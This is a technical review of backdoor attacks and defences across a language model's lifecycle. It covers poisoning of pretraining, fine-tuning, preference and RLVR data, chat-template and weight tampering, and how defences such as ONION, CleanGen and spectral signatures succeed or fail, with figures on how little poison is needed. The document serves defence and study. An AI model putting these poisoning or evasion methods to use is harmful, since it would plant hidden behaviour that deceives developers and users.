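# Backdoor defences across a language model's lifecycle: why most protect fine-tuning data for classifiers, and what is missing for RLHF, generation and deployment

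## Backdoors and the stages at which they can enter a language model

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a language model and that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a writing style or another condition. On all other inputs the model behaves as its owner expects, so ordinary use and testing give little reason for suspicion. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the model's training data, but they can also change the model's parameters directly.

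Researchers adapted many of the early attacks and defences from image recognition. Large language models then gave attackers more places to insert a backdoor. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which closes a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, lists pretraining, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and the examples inside a prompt. Defences also act at different stages. Some screen training data, some examine or repair a trained model, and some monitor the model while it runs. Anyone choosing a defence first needs to know how a backdoor could have entered the system.

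### A small example and its measures

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews "positive" or "negative", by inserting a rare token such as "cf" into some of the training reviews and labelling those reviews negative. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models process.) After training on the poisoned data, the classifier labels any review containing "cf" negative, however favourable the review is. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example.

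Suppose the training set holds 10,000 reviews and the attacker altered 100 of them. The poison rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or added, is then 1%. To measure the attack, a tester inserts the trigger "cf" into positive reviews and counts how many the model now labels negative. If 490 out of 500 flip, the attack success rate (ASR) is 98%. The tester leaves out negative reviews because the model would label them negative even without a backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of untouched reviews that the model labels correctly. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, require a viable backdoor to fire reliably and to leave clean performance close to that of an unpoisoned model.

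Real measurements are similar to these invented ones. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) reports the reverse experiment, in which trigger words make a model classify negative sentences as positive. A clean model mislabelled 4.2% of the triggered sentences, and a poisoned one mislabelled all of them. On ordinary sentences, the clean model's accuracy was 92.9% and the poisoned model's was 91.5%, though a refined version of the attack reached 93.1%. Because a clean classifier also makes mistakes, an ASR means little without the clean model's figure for comparison.

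When a model generates free text, researchers have to define what counts as a successful attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of triggered continuations that switched, and clean accuracy as the share of untriggered continuations that did not. The ASR also depends on how many attempts are allowed per prompt. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, report an ASR of 92.7% for a model that operates a computer's command line, but they counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the attacker's command. They argue that a deployed assistant encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable,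 but the figure is the share of prompts with at least one success, not the share of attempts in which the model misbehaves.

The poison rate is the least reliable of these measures. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough, at every size, to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A defender who relied on these percentages would have wrongly judged the largest model over twenty times safer than the smallest. Any reported poison rate should therefore be accompanied by the number of poisoned examples.

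### Dirty and clean labels

In the classifier example, the attacker added "cf" to positive reviews and labelled them negative. This is dirty-label poisoning, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples to the target label. In clean-label poisoning, the examples keep their correct labels. The attacker would add "cf" only to reviews that really are negative, and the model would learn to associate "cf" with the negative label because the two appear together.

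Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, describe the trade-off between dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. Dirty-label examples teach a stronger association, but they suit a victim who doesn't read the data before using it. Clean-label examples get past human checkers and still work if the victim replaces the labels, so relabelling defends only against dirty-label poisoning.

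The terms are harder to apply when the model writes its answers. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) treats the whole response to an instruction as the "label" and calls a poison clean-label if its response is meaningful and grammatical. One of its examples is an answer with promotion worked into it. While a checker can compare a film review with its label, checking an answer like this requires judging whose interest it serves.

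### The stages in order

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, divide the life of a language model system into eight stages, from data collection to maintenance. One stage, post-training alignment, covers three kinds of training that should be considered separately because they use different material from outsiders. What a defender can inspect also depends on who the defender is. A developer who trains a model can inspect the training data, a company that downloads the model usually cannot, and a company that rents access may see only output text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, treat this access as a requirement of any defence, ranging from full view of the parameters to text alone.

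Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it scraped from the public web, so anyone who can publish a page may contribute to it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker can ensure altered content gets in by buying expired web domains that a published dataset still points to, or by editing Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot. For $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large image-and-text datasets. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) estimates that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a pretraining set through Wikipedia alone. The developer has the corpus, but it is too large to read. Cryptographic fingerprints reveal whether a page has changed since it was fingerprinted, but not whether it was already poisoned.

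Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given answers to given prompts. The examples come from crowdworkers, open collections and users. Wan and colleagues point to Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection to which anyone may submit, and found that about 100 poisoned examples could change a model's behaviour even on tasks the attacker had not poisoned. A contributor to such a collection can write both the prompt and the answer. Firms that sell fine-tuning as a service accept whole datasets from customers. Souly and colleagues also mention hostile contractors, but acknowledge that researchers have studied the practicality of that route less. SFT data is relatively easy for defenders to inspect, because each prompt appears with its answer and software, and sometimes people, can check the set line by line.

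Preference training uses preference data, which are pairs of answers to the same prompt, marked to show which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from these pairs to score answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, consider a malicious annotator who writes prompts and picks the better answer but cannot write the answers, because the model generates both. Poisoning 0.5% of the data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Around 5% had to be poisoned for the backdoor to carry over to the final language model.

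Providers train on upvotes and downvotes from ordinary users as well as on the preferences of paid annotators. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how users who control only a prompt and a vote can plant false facts and insecure coding habits in a model. The attack needs no special trigger, but it enters through preference feedback, as a backdoor at this stage would. A defender sees the prompt, the answers and which answer was preferred. The attacker doesn't have to forge either answer, and much of the evidence of tampering is in the choice between them.

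In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. The problems and reference answers come from outside, often from the web or programming competitions. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, needed 200 poisoned problems, about 2% of the training set, to plant a backdoor, and did not change the checker. A defender can read the problems, the reference answers and the checker's code, but none of these contain the harmful responses, because the model writes them during training. A checker that scores only the final answer also ignores the rest of the response.

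Packaging covers what happens to a model between training and use. People attach adapters (small files of extra weights that adjust a model to a task), merge several models into one, quantize models (store the weights at lower precision to save memory), or edit selected parameters. Third parties who republish other people's models do much of this work. Li and colleagues describe an editing method that plants a backdoor with about 15 samples, and another attack in which the released model behaves normally until the user quantizes it. The defender usually has the model's files but not its training data, and for an edited model there may be no poisoned training set to search.

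A model file can also carry a backdoor in its chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can alter the template and republish the file so that it adds hidden instructions whenever a trigger phrase appears, without changing the weights or training data. In April 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a common format that bundles the template with the weights. The paper's poisoned test files passed all of the site's automated scans. Whether this counts as a backdoor "in the model" depends on whether "model" means the whole download, but the distinction makes little difference to a user who runs the file.

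During decoding, software chooses output tokens one at a time from the model's probabilities. The main outside input is the prompt, which may carry a trigger. Liu and colleagues also describe attacks in which doctored worked examples in a prompt mislead a clean model. Decoding matters more as a place to intervene than as an entry point. The model's operator can monitor the probabilities and the internal activity behind them, while a customer of a hosted service may see only the output text.

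A deployed assistant also reads retrieved documents, stored memories and the output of tools, which are programs it can call to search for, send or execute things. Outsiders write much of this material, in web pages, emails and support tickets. A contaminated document can change the answers of a clean model or deliver the trigger for a backdoor planted long before. The operator can inspect the documents, log the tool calls and restrict what the assistant may do. However, looking for strange strings will not always help. One trigger used by Hu and colleagues was any file path containing a certain company's name, which the victim's own requests would include during normal work.

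### Entry stage and point of action

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the injection of a backdoor, when the attacker corrupts the training, from its activation, when someone supplies the trigger. A defence can intervene at either point or in between. The entry stage is the stage at which the poison gets into the model or system, and the point of action is the stage at which the defence intervenes. The two are easy to confuse, especially when a defence is named after one stage and the buyer is worried about another.

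A filter on SFT data checks prompts and answers. However well it works, it won't catch a poisoned preference pair, because the pair is in a different dataset, used in a different round of training. A check on the finished model comes after both rounds and might catch a backdoor from either, since both change the same weights. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) takes this approach. Its threat model is a downloaded model that the attacker may have backdoored through SFT, RLHF or parameter editing. Judging only by when each defence is applied, and not by how well any particular method works, the two cover the following:

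| Where the poison enters | Can a filter on SFT data reach it? | Can a check on the finished weights reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | No | Yes |
| SFT examples | Yes | Yes |
| Preference pairs | No | Yes |
| RLVR problems | No | Yes |
| Adapters, merged, edited or quantized weights | No | Only if someone checks the exact weights that will run |
| Chat template | No | No |
| Prompts, retrieved documents, tool output | No | No |

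A "yes" in the right-hand column is weak assurance, because a late check has to find a behaviour without knowing its trigger, and often without the data that taught it. Hu and colleagues poisoned only the pretraining data and kept every later stage clean, yet the backdoor was still there at the end. Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. After the later training, the poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of clean command-line tasks. Someone who ran only these tests would have missed the backdoor. Li and colleagues tested defences from one phase of fine-tuning against attacks from another and found that the defences rarely worked.

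## Which stages published defences cover

A defence may fail against poison from a stage that its authors never tried. To find out what it covers, a buyer has to look at the experiments, and five questions are enough to place it:

1. Where does the defence act: on the training data, the training process, the finished weights, the incoming prompts, or the output as the model writes it?
2. At which stage did the poison enter in the experiments?
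3. What task did the tested model perform?
4. What access to weights, data or other models does the defender need?
5. Which attacks did the authors try, and with how much poison?

CleanGen, a 2024 method, acts during decoding. It compares a suspect model's token probabilities with those of a second, clean model. When the suspect model gives a token far too high a probability, CleanGen replaces it with the clean model's choice. The defender needs token probabilities and a clean model, but no training data. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists three attacks that CleanGen tackles. All three poison SFT data, and the task is free-text generation, so those tests provide little evidence about poisoned preference votes. CleanGen might still help there, since it doesn't depend on how the model learned the behaviour, but that is a guess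 these three attacks don't test.

Published labels for the stage a defence covers can mislead. Zhou and colleagues classify BEEAR, which repairs a model by perturbing its internal representations, as a "pre-training" defence. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences for models that generate text, classifies it as post-training. The disagreement is probably about terminology, since Zhou and colleagues use "pre-training" broadly enough to include removing bad examples from a classifier's training set, which most people would call fine-tuning data. It is safer to classify a defence by what it acts on.

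Work that mentions RLHF also may not cover attacks on that stage. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments at the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived further supervised training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The researchers tested reinforcement learning as a way to remove a backdoor the model already had, so the experiments provide no evidence about poison introduced through the preference data.

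Li, Liu and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a model: all its parameters, the parameters of an adapter, the probabilities of output tokens, and text alone. CleanGen needs token probabilities, yet Zhou and colleagues call it black-box, a term that Li, Liu and colleagues reserve for access to text alone. Some defences also need materials, such as the weights of the same model before and after instruction tuning, or harmful questions paired with safe answers. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that the defence may fail or even backfire if the harm in those questions differs from what the attacker planted.

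Test results should state the amount of poison alongside the name of the attack. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers generally test defences on a single task's dataset, at an arbitrary poison rate. They want web-scale experiments with much lower rates.

### What survey authors report

Several surveys comment on what the published work covers. Their claims are expert judgements given without counts, although two of the surveys include tables from which a reader can make a count.

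Sheng, Han and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* that most defences applied only to text classification, and that none could handle every attack on every task. Of the 17 defences in their summary table, 13 cover only text classification. Three more also cover named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text), and two of those three handle question answering as well. Only a detector by Fan and colleagues (2021) covers generation, specifically machine translation and dialogue. The table supports the claim about most defences as of 2022, at least for the works that Sheng and colleagues had collected.

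Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) also write, in the December 2024 revision of *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, that defences focus on text classification and overlook generative models, particularly large ones. Their table of reviewed papers, sorted by task, lists 20 defence papers under news and topic classification and 14 under toxicity detection, with several in both groups. It lists four for question answering, one for machine translation, and none for summarisation, language modelling or instruction tuning. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete. For example, the table omits CleanGen from its generation rows, although the text describes the method. But adding a few missing papers would not close a gap this large.

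Liu and colleagues (2024) focus on stages of training more than on tasks. They report that other researchers had demonstrated threats to instruction tuning, alignment (by which they mean training on human preferences) and conversational training, but that few had tried to defend against them. This gap is separate from the focus on classification, because a defence could protect free-text generation very well and still have been tested only against poisoned supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples.

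Zhou and colleagues found in 2025 that most backdoor attacks on large language models focus on classification and similar tasks, while generation tasks such as planning by agents and fact verification are less explored. This finding is about attacks rather than defences, but the two are connected because researchers can only test a defence against attacks that someone has built. Zhou and colleagues also record the known defences for each attack they review. They found none for one attack on multi-turn chat models, and they note that the existing defences against BadEdit, a parameter-editing attack, either didn't work or didn't apply.

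Li, Liu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reviews of backdoor attacks concentrate on traditional classifiers and on encoders, models such as BERT that represent text but don't write it. They add that these reviews have not kept up with recent methods. They cite only one review as evidence, and their criticism is about the reviews, not the research they cover. If they are right, generation appears neglected partly because of what reviewers chose to read, which is a reason to look at the experiments directly.

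### What the BackdoorLLM benchmark tests

Li, Huang and colleagues built BackdoorLLM because earlier work had concentrated on images and classification. It is a good place to check which entry stages researchers consider, since its designers wanted broad coverage and ran over 200 experiments. They include four families of attack:

- Data poisoning adds triggered examples to the training set. All five attacks in this family enter through SFT.
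- Weight poisoning changes the model's parameters directly, using BadEdit.
- Hidden-state attacks add a steering signal to the model's internal activations while it runs.
- Chain-of-thought attacks put doctored worked examples in the prompt, so that the model copies a false step into its reasoning.

None of them enters through preference training. Li, Huang and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr's attack on human feedback as an example of data poisoning but did not include it. They also left out poisoned pretraining corpora and the problems used in RLVR.

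The defence experiments are narrower still. Li, Huang and colleagues tested seven defences, all against data poisoning, because they found few public defences for the other families of attack. This gap may matter less for weight editing on newer models. BadEdit made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer on 99.5% of triggered film reviews, but Llama-3-8B did so on only 60.7%, compared with 48.1% without the trigger. Chain-of-thought attacks, for which the benchmark also has no defence results, worked better on stronger models. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's exact wrong answer 8.6% of the time, while the far more capable Llama-3-70B did so 84.4% of the time.

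For the defence tests, Li, Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat and two kinds of backdoor. In targeted refusal, the trigger makes the model refuse an ordinary request. In jailbreaking, it makes the model comply with a harmful one. The jailbreaking training set contained 400 triggered examples and 400 untriggered ones, a poison rate of 50%, which no outside contributor to a large dataset could hope for. (In a separate test with 100 poisoned examples, three of the attacks still succeeded more than 80% of the time.) The averages over the five attacks were:

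| Defence | ASR, targeted refusal | ASR, jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantizing the weights to 4 bits | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (removing) half of the weights | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing the randomness of decoding | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW (further training that makes the model's layers behave consistently) | 4.7% | 85.6% |

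The undefended jailbreaking figure of 84.2% comes from the benchmark's main attack results. Li, Huang and colleagues print 96.1% in their table of defence results, but this looks like a copying error, because the five values behind that average exactly match the ones they report for sentiment classification. Every defence seems to lower the ASR when compared with 96.1%, but only CleanGen does when compared with 84.2%. Their remark that some defences raised the ASR also fits the lower figure, though the apparent increases from pruning and CROW are tiny, at about two of the 120 test prompts per attack.

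With CleanGen, the model still complied with 42.2% of the triggered harmful requests, which is a poor result but the best of any defence on jailbreaking. Before any poisoning, the same model complied with 26.3%, so CleanGen removed around three quarters of the increase caused by the backdoor. Pruning also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The seventh defence, which used GPT-4 to detect triggers in prompts, struggled to identify the triggered prompts in the refusal task.

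Li, Huang and colleagues think backdoors that cause refusal are easier to defend against than those that cause jailbreaking because the trigger produces the same stock sentence every time, which a defence can learn to suppress, whereas harmful answers differ with every request. The researchers also suspect that fine-tuning a model on clean data can weaken its safety training, which would help the attacker. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not test either separately, and all the experiments used single-turn prompts on one 7-billion-parameter model. Even so, a defender shouldn't treat success against refusal backdoors as evidence that a defence works against jailbreaking.

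### Fifteen defences placed by the five questions

The table below applies the questions to a sample of fifteen defences from 2021 to 2025, drawn from those that Sheng and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Li, Huang and colleagues review or test. The survey authors seldom record where the poison entered, so most answers in that column are inferences from the attacks. "Labelled data" means the examples used to train or fine-tune a classifier, the classifier's equivalent of SFT data. "Before delivery" means the defender receives a classifier that someone else has already backdoored.

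| Defence and method | Acts on | Poison entered through | Task | Defender needs | Attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKI (2021): removes examples that contain suspect keywords | Training data | Labelled data | Classification | Training set, hidden states | Inserted sentences |
| ONION (2021): deletes words that spoil fluency | Prompts | Labelled data; pretrained weights | Classification | Text only | Rare words, inserted sentences |
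| BDDR (2021): removes or replaces words that sway the prediction | Prompts | Labelled data | Classification | Output scores | Inserted words and sentences |
| Fan and colleagues (2021): changes one word at a time and measures the effect | Prompts | Training pairs | Translation, dialogue | Model's output | Trigger words |
| T-Miner (2021): generates texts that flip the label and searches them for triggers | Finished model | Before delivery | Classification | A hidden layer | Trigger words |
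| CUBE (2022): clusters examples and keeps the largest group | Training data | Labelled data | Classification | Training set, trained model | Word and sentence triggers |
| Trigger Breaker (2022): mixes and shuffles training texts | Training | Labelled data | Classification | Control of training | Sentence structure and style |
| Piccolo (2022): reconstructs likely trigger words | Finished model | Before delivery | Classification, entity recognition | Full weights | Character, word and sentence triggers |
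| PerD (2022): compares reactions to altered inputs with those of known models | Finished model | Before delivery | Classification, entity recognition, question answering | Output scores, sample models | Character, word and sentence triggers |
| Honeypots (2023): adds a module that absorbs the backdoor | Training | Labelled data | Classification | Control of training | Words, sentences, style, structure |
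| PSIM (2024): flags inputs that get suspiciously confident answers | Prompts | Published weights | Classification | Full weights | Words, sentences, structure |
| BEEAR (2024): perturbs internal representations to remove unsafe behaviour | Finished weights | Not recorded; one model was RLHF-tuned | Free text | Full weights | Triggers that unlock harmful answers |
| CleanGen (2024): replaces suspect tokens | Decoding | SFT data | Free text | Token probabilities, clean model | Instruction poisoning, multi-turn triggers |
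| Chain-of-Scrutiny (2024): has the model check its reasoning against its answer | Prompts and answers | Not recorded | Question answering | Text only | Trigger tokens |
| CROW (2025): trains the layers to behave consistently | Finished weights | SFT data | Free text | Full weights, clean examples | BackdoorLLM's five SFT attacks |

The sample supports the two parts of the survey's claim unequally. The weaker part is that defences are validated mainly on classification, which fits the older defences but not the newer ones. Of the ten defences from 2021 to 2023, only the one by Fan and colleagues handles generated text. Four of the five from 2024 and 2025 go beyond classification, the exception being PSIM. The shift is probably less steep in the field than in the table, because most of the early entries come from Sheng and colleagues' survey of language processing in general, while the later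 ones come from work on large language models and were selected to suit them. The sample also stops in 2025, so it can't show the state of the field in late 2026. A buyer who wants a defence tested on free text has several to consider, but those tests may not be hard enough, since a stock refusal was much easier to suppress than a jailbreak.

The evidence supports the part about entry stages much better. In nine of the fifteen rows, the poison entered through labelled data, SFT examples or the training pairs of a translation or dialogue system. In four others, the defender received a model whose weights were already compromised. No row has a confirmed test against poisoning of preference pairs, the pretraining corpus, RLVR problems, or the documents and tool output that an assistant reads. Published attacks cover preference training better than defences do. Zhou and colleagues describe several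 besides Rando and Tramèr's, including RankPoison, which selects the preference labels most worth corrupting, and Best-of-Venom, which adds poisoned preference pairs.

BEEAR may be an exception. Zhou and colleagues list an RLHF-tuned Llama-2 among the models it defended, but don't say whether the backdoor entered through the preference data. *Backdoor Collapse*, which the sample leaves out, also allows for RLHF. Both methods repair a finished model, so neither would help a developer find the bad preference pairs or stop a reward model from learning them.

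Defences that harden a model's safety training, so that later fine-tuning on harmful data does less damage, are also largely untested on RLHF. Li, Liu and colleagues review three of these, Vaccine, T-Vaccine and Booster, and report that researchers have validated all of this work within SFT. It is still unclear whether the methods carry over to RLHF or DPO. The same review cites an attack by Rosati and colleagues that reverses the preferences in RLHF and that existing defences have severe difficulty handling. This is only indirect evidence about backdoors, because the methods protect against a general loss of safety, which needs no trigger.

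## Screening labelled fine-tuning data

A backdoor in a classifier has to link a trigger to one label. Defenders can look for that link in the training set, in the model's internal activity, or in how its predictions change when they alter the input. This gives them more evidence than they have when a backdoor enters at any other stage.

Of the methods below, label-correlation z-scores, activation clustering and spectral signatures clean the training set. Product-of-experts training leaves the poisoned examples in place but changes what the model learns from them. ONION, STRIP and RAP screen inputs at test time, so they also work for someone who downloaded a classifier and never saw its training data. Every method here except ONION depends on a fixed set of labels, which free-text answers lack.

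### Counting words against labels

The simplest check needs no model. Liu and colleagues mention a filter that uses z-scores to find words, phrases and sentence structures that accompany one label suspiciously often. For a single token, the standard calculation is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training texts that contain the token, $\hat{p}$ is the share of those texts that have the label, and $p_0$ is the label's share of the whole dataset. The denominator is the standard deviation that $\hat{p}$ would have if the token were unrelated to the label.

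In the earlier example of poisoned film reviews, the token "cf" appears in 100 reviews, all labelled negative, and about half of all the reviews are negative. Then z = (1 − 0.5) / √(0.25/100) = 10, a value that would almost never occur by chance. If the trigger were a more ordinary word that also occurs in 400 clean reviews, half of them negative, it would appear in 500 reviews, 300 of them negative. Then $\hat{p}$ is 0.6 and z = (0.6 − 0.5) / √(0.25/500), or about 4.5. With balanced labels, the formula reduces to $k/\sqrt{k+m}$, where $k$ is the number of poisoned texts and $m$ is the number of clean texts that contain the same word.

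A z-score of 4.5 would be decisive if the defender were testing a single word, but the defender doesn't know the trigger and has to test the whole vocabulary. A harmless word scores above 3 by chance about once in 740 tests, so among 20,000 words the defender should expect around 27 false alarms at that threshold. To keep the risk of even one false alarm at 5%, the defender can allow each word a risk of only 0.05/20,000, which puts the threshold at about 4.6. The rare trigger scores well above that, while the ordinary one falls just below it. Testing two million phrases as well would raise the threshold to about 5.5.

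Raising the threshold does not filter out words that legitimately predict the label. If "terrible" occurs in 1,000 reviews and 90% of them are negative, its z-score is about 25, far above that of "cf". A person therefore has to review the flagged words and judge which ones should not predict the label. Deleting every review that contains a flagged word would discard much of the best training data.

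### Finding a second group within one label

Activation clustering uses the model's internal activity instead of its vocabulary. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) sets out the procedure:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the model computes its answer.
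3. Shorten these lists with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Sort the examples into two clusters and inspect them.

Defenders usually do this for one label at a time. In the example, the reviews labelled "negative" include thousands of negative ones and 100 favourable ones that contain "cf". The model gives both kinds the same label for different reasons, so its activations may differ between them. The clustering step always returns two groups, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether the split is a sign of poisoning. The usual warning sign is an abnormally small, tight cluster.

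Spectral signatures, a method from image classification, gives each example a score instead of a group. Let $h_i$ be the activations of example $i$ and $\mu$ the average over all examples with that label. The defender finds the direction $v$ along which the examples vary most, which is the top singular vector of the matrix with rows $h_i - \mu$, and computes

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

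The defender then removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. This works if the trigger causes the direction of greatest variation. Suppose poisoned examples make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples with a given label, and their average lies a distance $D$ from the average of the clean ones. Mixing the two groups adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ to the variance along the line between their averages. If this exceeds the largest natural variance in the data, the direction of greatest variation will point towards the poison. Two-way clustering depends on the same quantity, which is how much the variance within clusters falls when they separate poisoned from clean examples.

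With 100 poisoned reviews among 5,100 labelled negative, $\varepsilon$ is about 2%, and $D$ has to be roughly seven times the natural standard deviation along the widest direction. If the attacker had poisoned 2,000 of the 10,000 reviews, $D$ would have to be only a little over twice that standard deviation. With only ten poisoned reviews, it would have to be about 22 times. These figures are rough and assume the same natural spread in both groups, but the fall in the required $D$ explains why both methods look much better at high poison rates.

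### Training around the shortcut

Product-of-experts training relies on triggers being easy to learn and doesn't try to identify poisoned examples. A small, weak model trains alongside the main one and learns the trigger first, which leaves the main model with little to gain from learning it. Denoised product of experts (DPoE), from 2023, uses one such "trigger-only" model. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Graf, Liu and Chen, 2024) extended it to several, as nested product of experts (NPoE), for datasets with more than one kind of trigger.

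During training the two models' predictions are multiplied together. If $r$ is the main model's probability distribution over the labels and $b$ the small model's, the combined prediction is

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log r + \beta \log b)$$

where $\beta$ sets the small model's influence and softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1, the small model has learned to give "negative" a probability of 0.99 whenever it sees "cf", and the main model is undecided at 0.5. The combined probability is then 0.99. The correction that reaches the main model's output is proportional to the gap between the combined prediction and the label, which is 0.01. A main model training alone would have a gap of 0.5 and receive a correction fifty times larger. On ordinary reviews the small model is much less sure, so the main model still has to learn the task. After training,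 the defender discards the small model and uses only the main one.

The "denoised" part deals with false labels. The main model processes each example twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and the training penalises disagreement between the two predictions. Calling these $r^1$ and $r^2$, the full objective is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(p) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(r^1, r^2)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss on the combined prediction, the second measures how much the two distributions differ, and $\alpha$ balances them.

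NPoE replaces $\log b$ with a weighted sum over several small models, $\sum_j g_j \log b_j$. Another small network sets the weights $g_j$ for each example. The defender first inserts invented triggers of several types into a small clean dataset and trains each small model to recognise one type. The invented triggers don't have to match the attacker's.

Settings such as $\beta$ are hard to choose because the defender has no triggered examples to test on. Graf and colleagues collect the training examples on which the small models are confident and the main model is not, and treat these as probably poisoned. If the small models catch only one of three triggers, the collection will contain only that one, and the defence will seem to work perfectly despite missing the other two. Graf and colleagues therefore also check how much of the dataset each setting flags.

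### Deleting words that don't belong

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, use a separate language model, GPT-2, to look for words that spoil a sentence. They measure this by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

ONION computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole input, then, for each word $i$, the perplexity $p_i$ of the input with only that word removed. The suspicion score of word $i$ is the drop in perplexity, $f_i = p_0 - p_i$. ONION deletes every word that scores above a threshold and passes the rest to the classifier. The defender uses clean examples to set the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy.

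ONION's scores for triggers and harmless words overlap. In one poisoned review, ONION deleted both the trigger "tq", which scored 211, and the name "Jagger", which scored 86. The trigger "mb" scored 86.88 in another review, while the harmless word "soccer" scored 86.90 in a clean review, so no single threshold could have caught "mb" and spared "soccer".

The main experiments used two kinds of classifier, including BERT, and three datasets. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, a rare-word backdoor in BERT had an ASR of 100%. ONION lowered it to about 40%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.9%. Of 912 triggered reviews, ONION missed the trigger in 222, and the backdoor fired every time. It deleted the trigger in the other 690, but the classifier still gave the attacker's label to 18% of them. Setting the threshold to zero reduced the overall ASR to 15.6%, but lowered clean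 accuracy by 1.9 points instead of 0.9. The rare-word data that the researchers released has a poison rate of 5%.

ONION did worse when the trigger was a whole sentence, leaving an ASR of 75.6%. In an earlier version of the paper, Qi and colleagues also applied ONION to the training set, deleting odd words before BERT learned from them. This cut the rare-word ASR from 100% to 13.3%, but the sentence trigger still worked 97% of the time because ONION deleted only some of its words and the rest served as a trigger.

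Long texts are another problem, because perplexity averages over all the words. Adding an odd word that contributes 10 units to the sum in the formula raises the perplexity of a 20-word sentence from 60 to about 79, so deleting the word lowers it by about 19. In a 200-word review with the same initial perplexity, deleting the word lowers it by less than 2. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) reports that ONION could not defend the long film reviews of the IMDB dataset at all, and that checking an input took 1.52 seconds on average. Other researchers got much better results from ONION on IMDB when the trigger was a single rare word, as the comparison below shows. Different attacks or thresholds may explain the disagreement.

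### Disturbing the input and watching the label

A trigger that works on any input still works when the rest of the input is altered. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) used this to test inputs to image classifiers by blending each incoming image with many others and checking whether the prediction stayed the same. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapted the test to text by making 100 copies of each input and replacing a random 70% of the words in each copy with important words from other texts.

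STRIP measures the uncertainty of the predictions by their entropy. If $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of label $i$ for copy $n$, there are $M$ labels and $N$ copies, then

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

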